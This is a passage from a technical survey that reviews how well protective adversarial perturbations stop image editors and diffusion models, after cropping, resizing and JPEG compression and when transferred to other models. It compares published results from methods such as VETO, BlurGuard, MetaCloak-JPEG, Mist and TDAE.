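A perturbation that works on the saved file might be expected to do roughly the same thing, only more weakly, after a mild transformation. Tan and colleagues show that it can do something entirely different. They choose several settings θ of a transformation, such as three JPEG qualities, assign a different wrong label to each, and solve

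$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i} L\big(f(T(x+\delta;\theta_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

This is the EOT objective, except that the target y now depends on the transformation. They also used ordinary EOT over a narrow range around each setting, so that a scale factor of 0.45 would produce the same label as 0.5.

With a budget of 8/255 and full access to a ResNet-50 classifier, a single perturbation produced its three labels at these rates:

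| Transformation | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factor of about 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| JPEG quality of about 20, 50 or 80 | 87.7% | 96.2% | 98.4% |

Across eight classifiers and four kinds of transformation, the average success rate never fell below 66%. An attacker can also assign the correct label to one of the settings, so the picture looks harmless until someone resizes or compresses it.

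The two-pixel example suggests why this is possible. The perturbation (ε, −ε) shifts the score by +5ε without the swap and −5ε with it, while (ε, ε) shifts it by only +ε in both cases. With the same budget, the opposite effects are five times as strong as the matching ones. A real picture has many thousands of values to adjust, and the perturbation has only a few conditions to meet, so there is much more freedom. These results rule out any general argument that success at full size must carry over to half size, so the owner has to include half-size copies in the loss and test them. They do not mean that an ordinary protective perturbation will reverse its effect when a website shrinks the picture.

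Tan and colleagues also used this dependence to protect photographs. They perturbed each photograph so that an object detector would work normally on the whole picture but miss the objects when someone zoomed in. With YOLOv3, the perturbation hid 95.2% of objects at zoom factors between 2 and 2.5. Outside that range, the detector still found 99.0%.

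## Tests after cropping, resizing and compression

Ruiz and colleagues, who attacked face editors in 2020, also tested blurring, one of the simplest things a user can do to a perturbed portrait before editing it. Blurring defeated the attack when the attacker did not know the blur's type and strength. They then developed a "spread-spectrum" attack that uses a different blur at each gradient step, cycling through a list of types and strengths. Perturbations computed this way remained effective after blurring. The method is close to expectation over transformation (EOT) with one transformed copy per step, except that the blurs come in a fixed order instead of at random.

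That test covered only blur, and the attacker had the generator's weights. Later experiments that added compression, cropping and resizing had less encouraging results for image owners.

### EOT and fine-tuned models

Zhao and colleagues perturbed faces and paintings with AdvDM, applied medium-strength JPEG compression or Gaussian blur, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the resulting images with LoRA. They then repeated the test with an EOT version of AdvDM. A high FID or a low CLIP score means the protection worked.

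| Pictures and measure | Not processed | JPEG | JPEG, with EOT | Blur | Blur, with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, FID | 424.7 | 129.8 | 137.1 | 119.2 | 126.1 |
| Faces, CLIP score | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Paintings, FID | 251.1 | 210.5 | 222.3 | 218.2 | 221.3 |
| Paintings, CLIP score | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

For faces, blur removed practically all of the protection. In the same study, training on clean faces gave an FID of 119.8, and training on blurred, protected faces gave 119.2. EOT recovered between 2% and 3% of the FID lost to either operation. Measured by CLIP score, EOT did better in one case, recovering about a fifth of the loss from blur. For paintings, the two measures give different estimates of how much protection JPEG removed, since FID fell only modestly while the CLIP score more than doubled.

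Zhao and colleagues conclude that EOT does not help much, but they may have tested a weak version of it. Their published formula applies the transformation to the latent, as T(E(x + δ)), whereas a website transforms the picture, which gives E(T(x + δ)). Blurring a 64-by-64 latent differs from blurring a photograph. The formula may be a misprint, because one of the transformations they mention is a colour change, which has no obvious meaning for a latent. They also do not list JPEG among the transformations in the optimisation, so the JPEG columns may show how well EOT works against a transformation that was left out of the optimisation.

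Liu, Fan and colleagues (2024) reported that MetaCloak protected photographs better than earlier methods when the user transformed them before training. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as computing the perturbation on a pool of five surrogate models at staggered stages of fine-tuning, and averaging over blurred, cropped and flipped copies of the photographs.

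The surrogate models may explain part of the difference. AdvDM raises the loss of one pretrained model that is never trained on the protected pictures, while MetaCloak prepares for models that are already being trained on them. MetaCloak's EOT also did not have to handle JPEG compression, against which EOT helped least on faces in the other study. The outcome measures differed too, since MetaCloak was evaluated on whether a detector found a face in the generated pictures and whether it was the right person's, and neither FID nor the CLIP score tests identity directly. Preparing for transformations may also weaken protection on unprocessed photographs. In the comparison of seven protections on such photographs, MetaCloak did less damage to identity than ASPL, which does not prepare for transformations.

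### EOT on a transformer editor

Grebe and colleagues provide the clearest test of EOT on a generator, because they changed the optimisation and kept the editor, the judge and the 300 editing tasks the same. At each step, their EOT version of VETO averages the gradient over five copies of the picture:

- the picture as it is, so that the optimisation does not neglect direct editing;
- a random crop, at a scale of 0.78 to 0.98;
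- a copy resized by a factor of 0.45 to 0.95;
- a copy rotated by up to 15 degrees in either direction;
- a JPEG copy with a quality between 35 and 95, using the straight-through gradient.

The test used one fixed setting for each operation: a crop at a scale of 0.932, resizing by a factor of 0.831 and back, a rotation of 7.86 degrees, and JPEG compression at quality 71. It also included JPEG compression followed by resizing, to roughly imitate what social media sites do to images.

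The table gives relative edit success on FLUX.2. This is the edit success rate for protected pictures divided by the rate for unprotected pictures after the same processing, so a value of 1 means no protection. The LPIPS values are for the protected pictures before any processing.

| Protection and budget | LPIPS | Not processed | Crop | Resize | Rotation | JPEG | JPEG, then resize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
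| VETO, 4/255 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| VETO with EOT, 4/255 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| VETO, 8/255 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| VETO with EOT, 8/255 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| VETO, 16/255 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| VETO with EOT, 16/255 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
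| DeContext, 32/255 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| DeContext with EOT, 32/255 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

At a budget of 4/255, plain VETO is one of the strongest published protections for an unprocessed file, but it is almost useless after cropping, resizing or compression. Increasing the budget alone does not solve this. Quadrupling it to 16/255 makes the perturbation plainly visible, yet lowers relative success after JPEG only from 0.99 to 0.87.

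Increasing the budget improves protection much more with EOT. At 8/255, relative success falls from 0.91 to 0.09 after resizing, and from 0.99 to 0.55 after JPEG and resizing together. A budget of 16/255 lowers the figure for both operations to 0.16, but it raises the protected picture's LPIPS to 0.42. That is about eight times the limit Glaze's designers used for paintings, and few people would publish a portrait with that much visible distortion.

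EOT makes the perturbation less effective on unprocessed pictures, mainly at the smallest budget. At 4/255, relative success rises from 0.04 to 0.26, the same kind of trade-off as in the two-pixel example. At 8/255 and 16/255, the budget is large enough for the perturbation to work on all five copies, and the loss is only one or two percentage points.

Processing barely changes DeContext's results when it uses EOT, but DeContext was already much weaker than VETO before processing. After JPEG compression, alone or followed by resizing, it is slightly better than VETO with EOT at 8/255, though its perturbation is more visible. Averaged over the four single operations, relative success is 31% for VETO and 41% for DeContext. DeContext ran for far fewer iterations here than its designers recommend, as in the main comparison on VetoBench.

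These conditions favour EOT because each test setting lies well inside the range that the optimisation sampled, and the owner had the editor's weights. A user who crops a face out of a group photograph applies a much stronger crop than 0.932. The optimisation also never combined two operations, and at every budget JPEG compression followed by resizing leaves less protection than either alone.

### Placing the perturbation where JPEG keeps it

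JPEG is the hardest single operation for VETO with EOT at the two smaller budgets, and the way JPEG rounds may explain why. At quality 71, the standard brightness table gives the finest checkered pattern in an 8-by-8 block a step size of 57, so any coefficient below 28.5 becomes zero. A perturbation that uses its whole budget of 4/255 on that pattern produces a coefficient of only about 26, so JPEG erases it completely in a smooth part of the picture. At 8/255 the coefficient is about 53, which JPEG rounds up to 57. The coarsest patterns have step sizes below 10, so a much smaller perturbation can survive there.

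An owner could therefore do better by using coarser patterns in the perturbation. EOT with JPEG copies encourages this indirectly, and two other methods aim for it directly.

#### BlurGuard

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, start from the observation that protective perturbations add more fine detail than natural pictures contain. In a natural picture, power falls off steeply from coarse patterns to fine ones. A perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget may be hard to see and still stand out clearly in a plot of power against frequency, which gives removal methods something to work on. With P_b for the average power in frequency band b, they measure the discrepancy as

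$$L_{\text{freq}}=\max_b\ \Big|\log\frac{P_b(\tilde x)}{P_b(x)}\Big| ,$$

where x̃ is the protected picture. If the perturbation doubles the power in one band and hardly changes the others, the value is log 2, or about 0.69. The method then works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into regions with Segment Anything, a general segmentation network.
2. Give each region its own blur strength σ_r, and adjust these strengths to minimise L_freq.
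3. Fix the strengths and optimise δ to minimise an attack loss plus ten times L_freq.

With M_r for the mask of region r, the published picture is

$$\tilde x = x+\sum_r M_r\odot \mathrm{Blur}(\delta;\sigma_r).$$

The blur applies only to the perturbation, so the picture stays sharp. Each blurred value is a weighted average of neighbouring values, so it stays within the perturbation budget. Varying the blur strength by region can preserve the perturbation's fine patterns in foliage and remove them in a clear sky.

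Kim and colleagues used PhotoGuard's encoder loss, a budget of 16/255 and 80 ImageNet photographs, which they edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They processed each protected picture in seven ways and kept the result with the least remaining protection. Three of the seven combine JPEG, upscaling or added noise, and the other four are diffusion-based purification. The FID here compares edits of protected pictures with edits of the originals:

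| Protection | FID, not processed | FID, worst of seven | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 93% |
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 202.0 | 92.2 | 46% |
| Score distillation | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 39% |

The last column makes BlurGuard look better than it is. BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effect partly because that effect was much smaller to begin with. After processing, its FID is about 10% higher than AdvDM's and 17% higher than that of PhotoGuard, which uses the same loss as BlurGuard. Some of the remaining FID probably comes from upscaling and purification, which change a picture even without a perturbation.

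BlurGuard gave slightly more protection than PhotoGuard with less visible perturbations (an LPIPS of 0.21 compared with 0.34). The gain in protection was larger when Kim and colleagues combined BlurGuard with Mist's loss, where the worst-case FID rose from 91.0 to 137.9 at about the same LPIPS. With AdvDM's loss, it rose only from 98.3 to 101.8. Using a single blur strength for the whole picture lowered the standard version's worst-case FID from 107.9 to 96.6, so most of its advantage over PhotoGuard depends on varying the blur by region.

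Grebe and colleagues then tried BlurGuard on FLUX.2, using the attention losses of VETO and DeContext in place of an encoder loss. Relative edit success was as follows:

| Protection and budget | LPIPS | Not processed | Crop | Resize | Rotation | JPEG | JPEG, then resize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETO with BlurGuard, 4/255 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| VETO with BlurGuard, 8/255 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
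| VETO with BlurGuard, 16/255 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DeContext with BlurGuard, 32/255 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

At 8/255, BlurGuard matches EOT after resizing but does far worse after every other operation. Resizing mainly removes fine patterns, so a perturbation with few of them loses little. Cropping and rotation shift the perturbation relative to the editor's input grid, and restricting its frequencies doesn't protect against that. The weak result after JPEG is more surprising. BlurGuard matches the perturbation to the picture's spectrum rather than to JPEG's quantization step sizes, so it may leave fine patterns in textured regions, where JPEG rounds them away.

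With DeContext, the combination failed even on unprocessed pictures. LPIPS fell from 0.22 to 0.05, so the blur seems to have cancelled most of the perturbation.

The optimiser may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Grebe and colleagues used the sign of the gradient for each step, whereas Kim and colleagues normalised the gradient because they found sign steps too noisy when combined with the blur. The studies also used different outcome measures. An edit can be quite unlike the original edit, which raises FID, and still do what the user asked for.

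#### MetaCloak-JPEG

Like MetaCloak, Fardin and colleagues alternate between training a surrogate and updating the perturbation, but they add JPEG to the transformations, using a straight-through gradient for the compression step. They lower the minimum JPEG quality from 95 to 50 over the first half of the optimisation, because heavy compression at the start made the gradient unstable. They say that about 70% of the transformations include JPEG, though the probabilities they list add up to 85%.

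Their headline result is a "survival rate" of 91.3%. With δ′ for the difference between the compressed protected picture and the compressed original, the rate is

$$\sqrt{\cos(\delta,\delta')\cdot\min\big(1,\ \|\delta'\|/\|\delta\|\big)} .$$

The rate is the square root of the product of two measures, how well JPEG preserves the perturbation's direction and how well it preserves its size. The product is only 0.83, so taking the square root makes the figure look higher. More importantly, the rate measures whether the perturbation is still in the file, not whether it still disrupts a model.

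The MetaCloak-JPEG paper compared its method with PhotoGuard by measuring the denoising loss of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on compressed pictures at nine JPEG qualities. With a budget of 8/255 for both methods, MetaCloak-JPEG had a higher loss at all nine, by about 0.12 on average. But the test used only four faces, and each figure averages eight random draws with a standard deviation that is often as large as the difference. The loss on unprotected pictures, which ought to change smoothly with compression, jumps between 0.12 and 0.24 with no clear trend. The results table also still has a drafting note below it about filling in the exact numbers. The measure itself favours MetaCloak-JPEG, which maximises the denoising loss, while PhotoGuard's encoder attack does not target it.

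Fardin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune a model on the protected faces and generate pictures with it, and they call the work a proof of concept.

### Two studies of routine processing in 2026

Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* that protections for portraits struggle to withstand ordinary processing. Tang and Bharati (2026) conclude in *PREEMPT* that routine processing alone is generally not enough to defeat existing protections. Both papers tested PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM, so their conclusions appear to conflict directly.

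#### Portraits after JPEG and down-sampling

Sun and colleagues protected 100 celebrity portraits, then compressed them at JPEG quality 75, halved their size, or did both in that order, before running a generator on them. StarGAN edited the faces in two of the eight comparisons, and the diffusion-based tools InstructPix2Pix and IP-Adapter edited them in two others. In the remaining four, Hallo turned the portrait and an audio recording into a video of the person talking. The table gives the PSNR, in decibels, between the outputs for protected and clean portraits. A rise means that the outputs are more alike, so the protection has weakened.

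| Protection and use | Not processed | JPEG | Half size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery, GAN editing | 23.9 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| DF-RAP, GAN editing | 12.9 | 16.4 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| FaceShield, diffusion editing | 21.8 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| FaceLock, diffusion editing | 16.6 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| AdvDM, minimising version, talking face | 16.0 | 20.1 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Mist, talking face | 18.4 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
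| PhotoGuard, talking face | 18.3 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Silencer-I, talking face | 19.4 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 22.6 |

The results vary more than the conclusion suggests. DF-RAP loses most of its effect, even though it was designed to withstand the compression that social networks apply. It holds up fairly well against JPEG compression, but halving the picture removes its protection. The four protections against talking-face videos also weaken considerably. FaceShield's effect hardly changes, and FaceLock keeps most of its effect when the user applies both operations.

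For talking faces, adding JPEG compression to down-sampling raises PSNR by less than one decibel, and for FaceLock the two in sequence remove less protection than down-sampling alone. Sun and colleagues nonetheless emphasise that sequences of operations weaken protection more than single operations do.

The remaining effects are hard to judge because the reference is always the output for the clean portrait at full size. A clean portrait that has been through JPEG and down-sampling would also give a somewhat different output, but the tables do not include that case. A PSNR of 22 could therefore mean that some protection remains, or that none does and the remaining difference comes from the smaller picture. Grebe and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the success rate for unprotected pictures after the same processing.

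#### What PREEMPT compares

Tang and Bharati used a perturbation budget of 12/255 on faces, artworks and photographs of objects. They measured the similarity between two pictures with a face-recognition network for faces, a style network for art and a general-purpose feature network for objects. The first four columns of figures below come from their test of routine processing, and the last is the average over four kinds of edit with InstructPix2Pix.

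| Protection | Not processed | JPEG quality 50 | Blur | Crop | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.729 |
| AdvDM | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.824 | 0.270 |
| Mist | 0.901 | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.469 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.453 |
| Score distillation | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.459 |

The processing test does not appear to involve an editor. An unprotected, unprocessed picture scores 1.000, as it would if the network compared it with itself, and Tang and Bharati describe the column with that score as a comparison of protected and clean pictures before any transformation. When an editor is used, even unprotected pictures score only 0.729.

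The test shows that a feature network can still distinguish a protected picture from a clean one after JPEG compression, blurring or cropping. Between 71% and 98% of the original gap in similarity remains, depending on the method and the operation. But the test does not establish that an editor would still fail on the processed picture, so the conclusion about routine processing goes beyond the evidence. It also does not contradict the results of Sun and colleagues, who ran the generator after the processing. Their results and those of Grebe and colleagues are the relevant ones for an owner who wants to know whether the protection still stops editing.

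#### Several edits in a row

The more useful part of *PREEMPT* concerns users who edit a picture repeatedly. Tang and Bharati applied four operations in a row, either all edits of one kind or a mix of edits and transformations. In mixed chains that began with a transformation, similarity hardly changed before the first edit. This also fits the interpretation that their processing test didn't involve an editor.

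Tang and Bharati summarise each chain with a "survival ratio", the similarity after each step divided by the similarity before the first. For watermarks, which they tested alongside perturbations, the ratio uses the accuracy of the recovered message, and a fall is bad for the owner. For perturbations the ratio is misleading, because the owner wants an edit of a protected picture to have low similarity to the original. The falling curves that Tang and Bharati describe as a loss of protection may instead reflect edits that the perturbations disrupted as intended. The same doubt applies to their finding that a method's score after one edit explains only about 16% of the variation in its score over a whole chain.

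Their second measure, which is easier to interpret, takes the similarity of unprotected pictures to the original after the same chains of edits and subtracts that of the protected pictures. Repeated editing moved even unprotected pictures far from the original, with a similarity of about 0.49 after four edits of one kind and 0.64 after mixed chains. The protected pictures were further from the original at every step, for all four methods.

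This extra distance could arise even if the perturbation did not survive all four edits. Each edit starts from the output of the previous one, so if the first edit distorts a face, later edits inherit the distortion even when none of the perturbation is left. In chains made up only of edits, between 63% and 93% of the total fall in similarity occurred at the first edit. A user who disliked that first result would be more likely to start again from the published picture than to continue from a damaged copy.

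## Tests on models the perturbation was not computed on

Because an image owner rarely knows which generator an unauthorised user will run, protection usually depends on transfer. The difficulty of transfer depends on how much the target model differs from the surrogate.

The easiest target is a variant of the surrogate, such as a compressed or fine-tuned copy. A separately trained model with a different architecture is harder to attack. Closed commercial services are harder still, because their operators keep the weights secret, may process or check pictures before editing them, and can change the model or these steps without notice.

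Transfer can look better than it is when two models share an encoder. InstructPix2Pix was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and kept its encoder, so a perturbation shifts a picture's latent by the same amount in both. An encoder attack computed on one is effectively a white-box attack on the other. *DCT-Shield* reports that optimising on the encoder alone protects against a wide range of editing models. This is plausible for the many editors derived from Stable Diffusion 1, but the result gives little reason to expect protection against Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.2, which have their own encoders.

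### One perturbation for many pictures

A universal perturbation is a single δ that the owner can add to any picture. To compute it, the attacker averages the loss over many pictures x:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(G(x+\delta),\,G(x)\big)\Big].$$

Choi and colleagues computed universal perturbations for their restoration and translation networks, with a budget of 16/255. These perturbations did slightly less damage than ones made for individual pictures. They transferred to other networks to some extent, usually best between networks trained for the same task. SRGAN was an exception, since perturbations from translation networks damaged it as much as those from other super-resolution networks. Choi and colleagues again point to its GAN training as the reason.

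Transfer between image-to-image networks and classifiers was mostly weaker. However, a perturbation computed on the denoiser DnCNN fooled the classifier MobileNetV2 almost 50% of the time, even though attacks on DnCNN itself had largely failed. The denoiser removes fine, noise-like patterns, so the optimiser produced clusters of coloured pixels instead, which resemble the perturbations computed on classifiers. Perturbations computed on classifiers did not disrupt the denoiser.

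### One perturbation for four face editors

An owner who cannot predict the target can optimise against several surrogates at once, known as an ensemble. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CMUA-Watermark*, did this with a universal perturbation for four face-editing networks: StarGAN, AGGAN, AttGAN and HiSD. Using 128 training faces, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take a batch of faces and attack one network with PGD, averaging the signs of the gradients over the batch.
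2. Blend the resulting perturbation P into the shared one, W, by replacing W with αW + (1 − α)P.
3. Use the new W as the starting point for the next network, and repeat with further batches.

Averaging over faces favours patterns that work on faces in general. Balancing the networks is harder because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each network's influence on W depends on its step size. Huang and colleagues automatically searched for a suitable step size for each network.

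They measured damage only at pixels that the clean edit changes strongly, because a pair of added glasses affects too little of a face to matter in an average over the whole picture. An attack counted as successful if the average difference at those pixels exceeded 0.05. The table gives success rates on the CelebA test set:

| Method | StarGAN | AGGAN | AttGAN | HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal PGD | 84.5% | 99.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
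| With blending and averaging | 27% | 92% | 82.5% | 0% |
| With tuned step sizes | 99.0% | 100.0% | 20.4% | 5.0% |
| With both | 100.0% | 99.9% | 87.1% | 99.9% |

On HiSD, neither change alone raises the success rate above 5%, but together they raise it to almost 100%. The same perturbation also had success rates of 94% or more on two other sets of faces. The optimisation used all four editing networks, so these tests demonstrate transfer to new pictures but not to a fifth network.

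The gain came from balancing the ensemble. Huang and colleagues also tried transforming the pictures, but when they added Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding to a universal attack with momentum, success fell from 2.0% to 0.3% on AttGAN and from 4.4% to 0.5% on HiSD. These baseline figures need some caution because the same table appears to contain a copying error. It gives three attacks identical FID values on every network, although their success rates on StarGAN range from 3% to 100%.

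The 0.05 cut-off for success is also lenient. Huang and colleagues ran the edited faces through a liveness detector, software that checks whether a camera is looking at a real person. On HiSD, the attack reduced the share of faces that the detector confidently accepted from 63.3% to 3.9%. On AGGAN, the share fell only from 65.9% to 55.5%, even though the attack's nominal success rate was 99.9%.

### Three approaches for diffusion models

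#### Mist and the combined loss

Mist, the method of Liang and Wu, combines AdvDM's denoising loss with an encoder loss that pulls the latent towards that of a chosen target picture r:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ w\,\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\Big[\big\|\hat n_\theta(z_t,t)-n\big\|_2^2\Big]-\big\|E(x+\delta)-E(r)\big\|_2 ,$$

where w sets the balance between the two. If an unauthorised user fine-tunes the denoiser, the second term can still work, because it does not depend on the denoiser. Both terms depend on the encoder, though, so combining them offers no protection against a change of encoder.

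Liang and Wu tested Mist with a budget of 17/255 on textual inversion, on DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and on NAI Diffusion, a model for anime pictures. They also uploaded protected paintings to scenario.gg, a commercial service that learns a style from a user's pictures. They report that Mist protected the pictures in all these cases, but they show only sample images and give no success rates. NAI Diffusion is derived from Stable Diffusion, and scenario.gg may have used a related model in 2023, so a shared encoder could explain both results.

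The protection also leaves visible artefacts in the image. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Mist's artefacts as more noticeable than Glaze's, especially at higher strengths.

#### Flatter optima and changing prompts

In *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose TDAE, a method that can be added to existing attacks. It is based on the idea that a perturbation may transfer poorly if it sits on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss, because another model's loss has its peaks in slightly different places. A perturbation on a broad plateau is more likely to work on that model too.

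TDAE therefore rewards a high loss L and penalises steepness. If s is the direction of the gradient at the current perturbation, scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(\delta)-\lambda\,\frac{\big|L(\delta+h s)-L(\delta)\big|}{h} .$$

The fraction estimates the steepness. To optimise this, TDAE computes the gradient g₁ at the current perturbation and a second gradient g₂ a distance h ahead. When the loss is higher ahead, the update follows the sign of

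$$g_1-\frac{\lambda}{h}\,(g_2-g_1).$$

Suppose λ/h is 1 and the gradient for one pixel value is 3. If the gradient rises to 5 at the point ahead, the result is 3 − (5 − 3) = 1, and the update continues uphill. If it rises to 7, the result is −1, and the update moves away from the steeper region. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the work per step.

The second part of TDAE varies the prompt. At regular intervals, the method holds the picture fixed and adjusts the prompt's encoding to make the protected picture's edit as close as possible to the clean edit. It then improves the perturbation against this new encoding. This alternation resembles adversarial training and is meant to keep the perturbation from relying on weaknesses specific to one prompt.

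Zhang and colleagues protected photographs using Stable Diffusion 3 and asked InstructPix2Pix to "Add a lion". An attack on the denoiser's attention had little effect after transfer, but the same attack with TDAE disrupted the edit. This transfer is harder than transfer between fine-tuned copies because the two editors have different encoders. Zhang and colleagues report better protection than earlier methods on unseen models in general. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, point out that Zhang and colleagues' own results show weak transfer in the opposite direction, from InstructPix2Pix to Stable Diffusion 3. That direction matters more to owners because new editors are usually stronger than the surrogates available when a picture goes online.

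#### A shared semantic target

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* describes a universal perturbation that makes the model treat any picture as if it showed a chosen subject, such as a tiger. It acts on the denoiser's cross-attention layers, where the picture and the words of the prompt interact. With C_ℓ(x, c) for the output of layer ℓ given picture x and caption c, the training objective is

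$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\sum_\ell\Big(\big\|C_\ell(x+\delta,c_r)-C_\ell(r,c_r)\big\|_2^2-\big\|C_\ell(x+\delta,c)-C_\ell(x,c)\big\|_2^2\Big),$$

where r is a picture of the chosen subject and c_r is its caption. The first term makes the model respond to the caption "tiger" as it would if a tiger were present. The second weakens its response to the picture's real content. A version that needs no training photographs uses only the first term and replaces the photographs with random noise or jigsaw patterns.

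Training happens once, and protecting another picture then only requires adding the same pattern to its pixel values, which any phone can do. The paper reports that the pattern transfers strongly between diffusion editors and protects about as well as methods that optimise each picture separately. However, anyone who obtains the pattern can subtract it from every picture that carries it.

### Separating the sources of transfer

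These methods combine several changes, which makes it hard to tell what produces the transfer. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) separate the effects of some of them in a classifier experiment in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. They computed perturbations on the classifier VGG19 and counted how often other classifiers gave one particular wrong label. With 1,000 possible labels, a random guess would give that label 0.1% of the time.

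| Attack | VGG19 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Diverse inputs | 99.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Trained network, classification loss | 98.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 5.9% |
| Trained network, matching the target class | 97.4% | 45.5% | 42.9% | 26.7% |

Transforming the picture adds at most about two percentage points to the momentum attack. Training a network to produce perturbations for many pictures helps much more. The largest gain comes from Naseer and colleagues' method, which makes the features of perturbed pictures resemble those of many real pictures of the target class. They reason that the boundaries between classes differ from one classifier to another, while the features typical of a class are more widely shared. Their method also trains on transformed copies,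 so the last row does not isolate the effect of the semantic target.

The result supports the approach of the semantic-injection paper, although image editors might behave differently. It is less relevant to an owner who only wants to spoil an edit, because pushing the output in any direction is easier than steering it towards a particular one. TDAE's reported gains come from flatter optima and varied prompts, and *CMUA-Watermark*'s come from a balanced ensemble. Mist adds no mechanism for transfer beyond its second loss.

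### Variants of FLUX.2 and two editors at once

Grebe and colleagues computed VETO perturbations on a version of FLUX.2 compressed to 4 bits per weight. They then ran all 300 VetoBench tasks on four other versions, using the same protected pictures and a budget of 4/255:

| Version of FLUX.2 | Edit success without protection | Edit success with VETO |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed (surrogate) | 81.0% | 3.3% |
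| Full precision | 76.7% | 6.0% |
| Turbo, which needs fewer sampling steps | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the style of Berthe Morisot | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| Klein-4B, a smaller model | 70.0% | 4.3% |

People who run open editors at home often use compressed, faster or fine-tuned copies, so this kind of transfer is useful in practice. The first three targets are closely related to the surrogate. Klein-4B is a harder test because it has a separate, much smaller transformer and is not derived directly from the surrogate. It still belongs to the same family and appears to use the same image encoder, so the result does not show whether the perturbation would transfer to another developer's editor.

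For protection against two families, Grebe and colleagues optimised one perturbation on FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit together. At every step, they computed the gradient g_f for each editor f, divided it by its average absolute value and took the mean:

$$\bar g=\frac12\sum_{f}\frac{g_f}{\mathrm{mean}(|g_f|)} .$$

Without the division, the editor with the larger gradients would dominate the update. The results on VetoBench were as follows:

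| Budget and steps | LPIPS | Edit success, FLUX.2 | Edit success, FIBO-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 100 steps | 0.15 | 1.0% | 22.3% |
| 8/255, 200 steps | 0.16 | 1.7% | 20.3% |
| 12/255, 200 steps | 0.26 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 12/255, 400 steps | 0.26 | 1.3% | 8.3% |

A perturbation computed for both editors protects almost as well as one computed for a single editor. At 12/255, a perturbation computed for FIBO-Edit alone had left 10% of edits successful, although with only 100 steps. Protecting against both does require a more visible perturbation than protecting against FLUX.2 alone, because the more resistant editor determines the budget. For FLUX.2 alone, 4/255 was enough, with an LPIPS of 0.05. An owner who also wants protection from FIBO-Edit has to accept about five times as much visible change.

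The optimisation used both models, as it had used all four face editors. The test shows that a picture can be protected against two known editors at once, but it does not measure protection against an unknown one. Grebe and colleagues suggest that joint optimisation over a few popular models could also cover the many versions derived from them. Their two experiments make this plausible, but neither tests it directly.

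### Closed commercial services

Evidence on closed services is limited. Mist's examples from scenario.gg are from 2023 and include no numbers. The main quantitative test is by Nasery and colleagues, who ran their final experiments on 10 June 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image and xAI's Grok-Imagine-Image through the companies' developer APIs.

#### Conventional protections

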